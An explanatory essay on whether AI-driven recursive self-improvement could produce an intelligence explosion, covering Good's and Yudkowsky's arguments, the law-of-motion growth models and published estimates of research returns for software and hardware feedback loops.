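# Feedback Loops, the Scale of Intelligence, and Forecasting AI Beyond Human Experience

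## The argument and its three claims

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much past experience should limit their expectations. Some have long argued that it should limit them very little. They claim that AI that helps to build better AI could speed up progress, that human ability takes up only a small part of the range that minds could cover, and that people who expect modest change do so because they reason from ordinary life. Anyone who accepts all three claims will probably expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a high bar, since world economic growth rose sharply with both. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts growth at almost nothing before farming, perhaps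 0.1 percent a year after it, and over 1 percent a year during the industrial revolution.

For decades, people could only speculate about this. It is now a practical question because AI already does part of the work that the argument is about. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier.

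### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes this passage as the origin of the idea.

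Turing had expected something similar. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and traces Good's idea of an intelligence explosion back to a 1959 text. In the longer extract in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good says the machine would be the last invention that people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good's sense of how hard the machine would be to build but doesn't test the mechanism, which starts only once the machine exists.

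The weak point of the passage is the word "better", because Good doesn't specify how much better each machine would be or how soon it would be built. If each improvement is half the size of the previous one, the improvements never stop, but their total never passes a fixed level. This step of the argument therefore requires a measurement, though Good wrote only "unquestionably".

### Yudkowsky's additions

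Four decades later, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that appeared in an Oxford University Press volume in 2008. Yudkowsky kept Good's loop, in which an AI that becomes smarter also becomes better at making itself smarter, and added one claim about scale and another about bias.

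The claim about scale is that people hear "intelligence" and compare Einstein with the average person, when they should compare humans with other species. The distance from village idiot to Einstein is "a small dot" on that wider range. The claim about bias is that humans evolved to understand other humans by putting themselves in their place, and so read human traits into minds that lack them. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about a computer called Uncomp whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The participants still understood and retold the stories in strongly humanlike terms.

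That study is evidence about how people picture minds, but the current charge is broader and concerns how they picture the future. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with a chart of world output over two thousand years, which stays flat for most of that period and then rises steeply. A speech bubble at the far right, in the present, reads "My life is normal, and nothing weird ever happens".

### The loop, the scale and the diagnosis

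Each of the three claims could be true while the others are false, though people usually hear them together, as one picture of the future.

The loop is the claim that AI doing AI research can make progress accelerate. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. This can involve a program rewriting its own code, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it can equally run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. It can also run through hardware, when AI helps design or produce chips. Chan and colleagues focus on software because developers can put an improved AI system back to work almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

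"Intelligence explosion" is a much narrower term than "recursive self-improvement". Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Forethought's definition of recursive self-improvement includes even cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but we can infer little from this about whether an explosion will follow. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction, noting that a system may get better at making improvements for a few generations without any sustained acceleration. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process and the "singularity", a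 supposed end state, as the outcome.

The scale claim is that human ability covers a small part of the possible range. The diagnosis claim is that skeptics expect modest change because they anchor on ordinary experience, meaning they start from the life they know and adjust too little.

The feedback loop could operate even if the scale of intelligence did not extend far above humans. If the best humans are already close to what any mind could do on most tasks, AI could accelerate AI research at full speed and still level off slightly above the top of the human range. The result would be far more AI labour, but not far more intelligent AI. Forethought observes that recent economic models of the loop often track the efficiency of AI but not its intelligence, so the explosive growth in them is in the supply of labour. A forecaster who believed only in the loop would expect expert-level work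 to become abundant early, but would not expect a new kind of mind to result.

Without a feedback loop, AI does nothing to speed up research, but it might still improve a great deal if there is plenty of room above human intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies three yearly trends: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on computing grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these trends raise effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, roughly tenfold each year. They ran for a decade in which human researchers did most of the work. If they continued, and if ability kept rising with them, AI could go well beyond people at a pace that depends on budgets and factories.

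The diagnosis can be true on its own as well, because people can reach a correct conclusion for a bad reason. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad recalls a 1960 model which implied that continued growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. Someone who dismissed the model in 1960 because nothing like that had happened in their lifetime would have been right despite their poor argument. Growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

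The diagnosis can also be false while the loop and the scale are true. The philosopher Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but objects that research in most fields gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that recent gains cluster in tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and that AI agents working on open research questions kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, though he finds one credible. All three could be wrong about AI, but their mistake would be a judgement about research or training methods, and none of them visibly appeals to the normality of daily life. A defender of the diagnosis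 can answer that these aren't their real reasons, but that is a claim about psychology and needs its own evidence.

The claims also affect different parts of a forecast. The loop affects timing, by bringing the later stages of progress closer to the earlier ones. The scale affects how far AI can go and how long it remains roughly comparable to people on the way. The diagnosis affects only how much weight a forecaster should give to other people's doubts, and rejecting a biased estimate is not yet a reason to believe the opposite. The dramatic forecast, in which AI goes from roughly human to far beyond human within months, requires both the loop and the scale. Someone who gave each of them even odds and treated them as independent should give the pair one chance in four.

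Change could be large even if all three claims were false. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford what the best systems can do now, even without an intelligence explosion or any system smarter than today's.

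### Exponential growth, accelerating growth and jumps

Popular versions of the argument use "exponential" for anything fast. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, which can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. The loop requires accelerating growth, in which the percentage itself rises. A discontinuous jump is a single step that skips the levels in between. People confuse exponential growth with accelerating growth partly because an exponential curve also gets steeper. At a constant 10 percent, a quantity of 100 gains 10 in the first period and 11 in the second.

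The table follows an invented quantity that starts at 100.

| Month | Exponential: 10% every month | Accelerating: 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on | Jump: 10% a month, but fourfold in month 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 132 | 121 |
| 3 | 133 | 172 | 484 |
| 4 | 146 | 240 | 532 |
| 5 | 161 | 360 | 586 |
| 6 | 177 | 577 | 644 |

In the first month, the three quantities are indistinguishable. By the sixth, the accelerating quantity and the one that jumped are fairly close, and an observer who saw only the first and last values might well confuse them.

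A switch to faster exponential growth is also easy to mistake for continuing acceleration. 80,000 Hours describes a model in which cheap general-purpose robots raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. Growth would still be exponential, as it is today, and its rate would keep rising only if the machines also contributed to innovation. Forethought makes a similar point about AI research. If self-improvement only made everything happen ten times faster, the world would make as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade, but the curve would keep the same shape. Under the definition that Chan and colleagues use, this would already be an intelligence explosion, because the pace has to rise a great deal but doesn't have to keep rising. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim, because it requires progress to keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as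 researchers or chips.

Researchers also blur these distinctions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an explosion as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", with exponential growth as the result. This is inconsistent, because if each round is quicker than the last and brings a larger gain, growth is faster than exponential. The field has already had steady exponential growth for years, and an explosion would depart from that trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade.

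Feedback alone does not determine what kind of growth will follow. In the first nuclear reactor, built under Enrico Fermi in Chicago, each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. This is a positive feedback loop because the reaction's output became an input that increased further output. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi took the reactor barely past the threshold at which the reaction sustains itself, and radioactivity then doubled every two minutes until it had risen about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes. The doubling time stayed constant, so the growth was exponential, even though it was fast and driven by feedback.

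As for true jumps, 80,000 Hours says that people in early discussions took seriously the idea of an overnight intelligence explosion, but that few now find it plausible because experiments and training runs take time. Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis predicts a "discontinuity in human history", but this phrase describes the consequences, which perfectly smooth growth could bring about. Thorstad reports a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, passing through every level in between.

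### Real and apparent jumps

AI could also seem to leap while improving at a constant rate. Imagine a scale of ability from 0 to 1,000 on which all humans fall between 480 and 520, and an AI that starts at 0 and gains 40 points every year. For twelve years it is worse than everyone, and during the thirteenth it overtakes the entire human race. People who judge the AI by comparing it with themselves would see a sudden leap, although it gained as much in the thirteenth year as in the first. Yudkowsky described this as an "apparently sharp jump in intelligence" and attributed it to anthropomorphism, the habit of treating the dullest and the cleverest human as the two ends of the scale.

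An apparent jump results from the scale used to measure intelligence, not from the feedback loop. A sudden arrival of superhuman AI would therefore be poor evidence, on its own, that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. To distinguish an apparent jump from a real acceleration, forecasters can compare the rate of progress before, during and after AI crosses the human range, using a measure that isn't based on human performance. If the rate holds steady, the jump was only apparent. The distinction may be little comfort to a worker whom the machine replaces in the thirteenth year, but it matters to a forecaster, who could have predicted the steady progress but might have had much less warning of a real break in the trend.

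Such measures are hard to agree on, and the choice can change the answer. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so, as Forethought points out, the same record becomes exponential growth if one counts the odds of beating a fixed opponent. There may be no fact about which description is right. Definitions in calendar time avoid this problem, because if advances that would have taken ten years arrive in one, that is true on any scale of ability.

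## How feedback leads to fading, steady or accelerating growth

AI that helps to improve AI creates a positive feedback loop, but progress can slow down because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and fades if it grows more slowly.

A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how feedback can make progress slow down or speed up. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. The workforce keeps doubling, yet progress slows down.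 Suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. Research still gets harder, but the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months. The loop accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and fades if it takes more than twice as many.

### The law of motion

Economists have a standard equation for this. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and researchers now apply it to AI, for example in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it in this form:

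dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of AI software, which includes algorithms, training data and everything else that improves AI without more hardware. dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- R is research effort.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- λ (lambda) captures the loss from duplicated work. At λ = 1 there is no loss, and twice the effort gives twice the speed. At λ = 0.6, twice the effort gives only about 1.5 times the speed.
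- β (beta) captures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.4, every doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about a quarter, unless research effort rises to make up for it.

Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made and cannot repeat. They learned to remove duplicated text from training data collected from the web, and they corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data they train it on.

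So growth in A fades if the number of researchers is fixed, and stays steady only if research effort keeps growing. If effort grows by a constant percentage each year, as it roughly has with human AI researchers, the growth of A settles at the rate where the gain from extra effort offsets the rising difficulty. This happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. At r = 1.5, each doubling of cumulative research brings one and a half doublings of software. 80,000 Hours asks whether doubling the research going into algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, would at least double the algorithms' quality, which is the same as asking whether r is at least 1.

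### When AI supplies the research

Suppose that AI takes over all of the research and the hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as good then supplies twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R in the equation with a constant times A, and dividing both sides by A, gives the growth rate g:

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends on the level of the software itself. If λ is larger than β, each gain in A raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate never changes, and progress is exponential. If λ is smaller, each gain lowers the growth rate. Since r is λ divided by β, these are the cases where r is above 1, exactly 1 and below 1. (The letter is not standard. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.)

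Making R proportional to A treats AI software as a single quantity, although AI can improve by getting cheaper to run or by getting more capable. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, convert one into the other by counting any improvement as a doubling if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies would. Tadepalli objects that, on this logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI has to both get cheaper to run and master a growing share of research tasks. Each kind of progress has its own r, and the lower one determines whether the loop accelerates. It therefore seems safer to read a single value of r as the lower of the two.

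### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.4 and the first doubling takes six months. The formula for g implies that each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.87 for λ = 0.6, 1 for λ = 0.4 and 1.15 for λ = 0.2.

| Time in months | λ = 0.6, r = 1.5 | λ = 0.4, r = 1 | λ = 0.2, r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd doubling | 5.2 | 6 | 6.9 |
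| 3rd doubling | 4.5 | 6 | 7.9 |
| 6th doubling | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 11th doubling | 1.5 | 6 | 24 |
| Total for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 35 | 60 | 121 |

The three cases start out almost alike. After a year, software is about 4.5, 4 and 3.7 times as good as at the start, and measures of AI progress are probably too rough to tell these apart. A forecaster may have to wait years to see which case growth is following.

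The first column has a strange property. Its doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + ... = 6 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

(The exact ratio is 0.8706.) Software is a million times as good after about 43 months, and it passes every finite level before month 47. Mathematicians say such a model diverges in finite time, and call the point where it does so a singularity. By the date of the singularity, software has improved about 210-fold in the steady case and about 46-fold in the fading case.

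Growth in a fading loop never stops, and it can be fast. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

Knowing r is therefore not enough to predict when the model diverges. If λ and β are both half as large (0.3 and 0.2), r is still 1.5, but the model diverges after about 90 months. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, it diverges after 32 months. The starting speed matters just as much, because halving the first doubling time halves every later one. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and their median guess is that fully automated research would make doubling eight times faster. The first doubling would then take about 11 days, and the loop in the first column would diverge in about three months.

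### Why real growth would stop short of infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If an equation has a singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, some factor missing from the equation must take over before then. The 1960 model that had the world's population becoming infinite by 2026 was wrong because it left out such a factor. Growth that is exponential early on often turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a limit, and accelerating growth can flatten in the same way.

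The equation can still be useful despite a limit of this kind. In the example, software goes from 1,000 times its initial level in month 35 to a million times in month 43. If the equation failed at that point, it would already have described a millionfold increase correctly, and the predicted singularity would be only about three months away.

But growth would probably start to slow well before it reached a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting the same amount from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 30 doublings above the start, at about a billion times the initial level, and λ stays at 0.6, then r falls from 1.5 to 1 after ten doublings, and acceleration ends a third of the way up. At its fastest, software doubles every 2.6 months, a little over twice the starting pace. The steady decline in r is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden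 say it could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. But the example shows that a loop can begin above the threshold, with room for a billionfold improvement, and still produce only a moderate acceleration.

The time each improvement takes is another limit. In the accelerating column, the 30th doubling would take about three days and the 40th about 20 hours. Ord shows that a model can diverge only if the time for one trip around the loop, from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build, shrinks towards zero. If each trip took three months, but AI improved twofold on the first, fourfold on the second, eightfold on the third and so on, it would be 1,024 times as good after a year. Growth would be far faster than exponential, but AI's level would still be finite on every future date.

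Growth can accelerate forever without a singularity. If the speed of improvement is proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm, for example, the growth rate keeps rising but A never becomes infinite. The equation above excludes such cases because it makes growth depend on a fixed power of A, so whenever the growth rate rises, A becomes infinite in a finite time.

### The reactor comparison

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether those gains can stay large enough for the process to continue. He called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and used Fermi's reactor in Chicago to introduce the problem.

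A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. When k is below 1, there is feedback but no runaway growth. At k = 0.9, for example, 100 neutrons produce 90, which produce 81, and the reaction dies out after a total of 1,000 neutrons. Fermi's team raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. Each time, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. The last pull raised k to only 1.0006, which made the neutron level double every two minutes.

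The level took two minutes to double because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without them, k would have been only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to the same 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster.

The threshold k = 1 separates reactions that die out from those that grow exponentially, while r = 1 separates growth that slows from growth that accelerates. Uranium doesn't get better at splitting as the reaction goes on, so a reactor with a constant k above 1 belongs in the middle column of the table, not the first.

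Yudkowsky used k more loosely, as a label for three views of AI. In a "fizzle", with k below 1, developers build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the machines achieve little because the easy discoveries are gone. In a "combustion", with k slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", with k well above 1 even without the delayed neutrons, an AI reinvests its gains at once, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky favoured the last view but said the reactor was only an illustration of it, not an argument for it. He also noted that an intelligent agent looks for ways around an obstacle, while uranium bricks don't try to push the rod back out. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns so that historical evidence could count against it. Economists already had a curve of this kind, the law of motion.

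### Adding up several loops

AI development has more than one feedback loop, and a single r can't describe them all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general method. In its diagram, an arrow runs from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates without outside help only if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

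The worked example has two loops. In the first, existing software directly affects how fast researchers can improve it, with a strength of 1 − β, or 0.6. In the second, better software supplies more research, which produces better software, with a strength of λ. The totals for the three columns are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so this method sorts them the same way r does. One weak link can turn accelerating growth into fading growth. If a 1 percent improvement in software raised the supply of research by only half a percent, the second loop in the first column would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the total would fall from 1.2 to 0.9.

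In the last column of the table, AI keeps designing better AI, as Good described, but progress still slows down, so he was wrong that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if a scarce input holds the loop back. Their rough calculation puts today's loops below the threshold but getting stronger.

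Money adds further loops, since better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI again. Because chips and data accumulate alongside software, adding these loops together requires adjusting their strengths. In the simple case where research is proportional to software, the adjusted strength of the research loop is λ/β, which equals r. Growth then accelerates if r plus the strengths of the economic loops exceeds 1. A software loop with r = 0.5 would fade on its own, but it could be part of an accelerating system if the economic loops added more than 0.5.

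A total above 1 today may not last, because the elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of the work that suit it until the other parts make up most of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in AI training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need only a thousandth of the computing power it uses now, training would still need just over half as much as before. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

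### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides AI development into three loops according to what AI improves. Its estimates of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits are very rough.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | About a trillionfold |
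| Chip design | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to fit out factories and make the new chips | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Software is the fastest loop because developers can use an improvement without building anything first. Some improvements, such as better ways of prompting a finished model, don't even require the three months of training. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many of the new chips as there are AI chips already in use. Two loops of equal strength can therefore run at very different speeds, like chain reactions driven by immediate or delayed neutrons.

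AI companies will probably also automate software research first. The work happens entirely on computers, and the companies can record their own researchers doing it and train AI on the recordings. Hardware research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge in chip design passes from expert to apprentice at other firms, and experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production also needs capable robots, which have been slow to arrive.

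But the slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Robots that build more robots and factories would by themselves produce roughly exponential growth, so even slight improvements in robot technology would make growth in chip production accelerate, unless raw materials become too scarce. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50 percent for the software loop alone and about 80 percent for chip production alone.

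A weak software loop would therefore delay an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent it. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down. The hardware loops take over later, starting slowly because factories take a long time to build, but eventually becoming extremely fast. 80,000 Hours describes a split among forecasters, in which those who emphasise the software loop expect an intelligence explosion to take 3 to 12 months, while those who emphasise chips and robots expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

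## Whether research returns are high enough to sustain the loop

If AI took over all of AI research, whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend largely on whether r was above or below 1. Forecasters can estimate r before that happens by looking at how much extra human research effort each doubling of software took. The central estimates that Tadepalli collects lie between 0.8 and 4, so they fall on both sides of 1.

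The best-known reason to expect low research returns comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who concluded in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. As Chan and colleagues summarise the finding, maintaining the rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took substantially more research labour as the easy ideas ran out. But AI research could gain labour much faster than those fields did. Chan and colleagues estimate that at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

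Ideas can get harder to find even in a field where r is above 1. Computer hardware is one of the fields Bloom studied, and Forethought cites an estimate that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research halved the price of computing about seven times, which would make r about 7. That figure may be somewhat too high, and it counts spending on equipment as well as on people. Still, it shows that Bloom's finding establishes only that β is above zero.

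### Estimates from human research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, estimated r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research behind it grew. Their simplest example covers algorithms of every kind. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of Americans with programming jobs or computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. But few programmers do research on algorithms, and Eth and Davidson treat this figure with particular caution.

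The research group Epoch AI has better data on narrower fields. In computer vision, the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved about every nine months, and Epoch AI compared this with the growing number of researchers. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced new estimates for vision and for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, and added one for language models.

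| Field | Earlier central estimate of r | Ho and Whitfill's central estimate | Their 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Language models | – | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | – |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | – | – |

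Most of the central estimates are above 1, as is the entire interval for language models. But the intervals account only for statistical noise, and the data have more fundamental problems.

Ho and Whitfill used publications to measure research effort, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, modern language models depend on residual connections, a technique that became popular in computer vision. If those fields grew more slowly than the ones Ho and Whitfill counted, total research effort also grew more slowly than they assumed, and the true r is higher.

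All of these AI estimates measure research output by how much more efficient it became to train a system. Efficiency in running a system would matter at least as much to an automated laboratory, since it determines how many automated researchers the laboratory's computers can run. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research has similar returns for both kinds of efficiency.

Computing power also grew rapidly throughout the period, which probably makes r look higher than it would be on fixed hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from the growth in computing power.

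Eth and Davidson made rough corrections for some of these problems. They first raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because gains from better training methods multiply with gains from later refinements such as fine-tuning, and because new abilities matter more than lower costs. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because an automated laboratory with fixed hardware would no longer get more computing power for its experiments. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1.

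### What a sustained r above 1 would mean

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right and r stayed at that level. They average the estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is about how often software gains have recently doubled training efficiency. Each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

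The calculation is conservative in that it starts at today's pace and leaves out any immediate boost from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones. But it assumes that neither computing power nor data holds research back, and it uses a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by 2.6. Tadepalli caps λ at 1, the value at which no work is duplicated. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years, which would still be extraordinary but would give governments and companies twice as long to respond.

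### Adjusting r for an automated laboratory

Davidson and Houlden make the most detailed attempt to turn the historical estimates into a forecast. They start from the value for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Doubled | Cheaper training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Raised by 45% | Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
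| Cut by a quarter | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiplied by 9/16 | Larger computers no longer open up new easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Cut by 0.5 | Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

No single step is unreasonable, but the result is sensitive to every one. Davidson and Houlden's doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The same chain would have ended at 1.0 with the lower factor and at about 1.5 with the higher one.

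To account for uncertainty, they let r vary threefold in either direction, from 0.4 to 3.6, with every proportional change equally likely. Their estimate of about a 60 percent chance of acceleration follows directly from this range, which gives a 58 percent probability that r is above 1.

The forecast also depends on how much faster research would become on the first day of full automation. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That would provide 900 times as much thinking, but progress would speed up much less because researchers get in each other's way and experiments still need computing power. Five AI researchers surveyed expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a typical answer of 5, which implies a speed-up of about 10 for software alone. Other methods gave 15, 21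 and 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

They combined these ranges with a guess about how far software is from its limits and ran the model many times. The results give about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance for ten years of progress. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into four months is about 40 percent, and the chance for ten years is about 10 percent. They assumed that hardware and software each supplied half of recent progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

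One objection is that the formal presentation hides guesswork, since a reader who sees a simulation with a 60 percent result may not realise that the inputs are mostly judgement calls. Davidson and Houlden largely concede this, writing that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They are more confident in the broad conclusion that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. The equations don't make the assumptions any more reliable, but critics can see each assumption and change it, which is the model's main advantage over an informal guess.

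### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli estimates r separately for capability and efficiency, because the loop accelerates only if both values are above 1. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency means how much research each unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

Both are necessary. If AI kept getting cheaper but never learned to do new tasks, the tasks left to humans would hold back research. With Tadepalli's baseline values, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise output to at most six times what people achieve alone, even if it cost nothing to run. If it could do 90 percent, the limit would be about 370 times.

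Suppose AI learned to do almost every task but never got cheaper. The same computers would have to spread their work over more tasks, so total research could never exceed what the existing people and AI systems produce together. As problems got harder, this fixed workforce would make slower progress.

The returns on efficiency are fairly simple to measure. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed result has fallen, and finds that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies, grew about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubled only slightly more often than research effort, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

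Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an AI model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Each doubling is estimated to let AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. Together, these numbers give an r of 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

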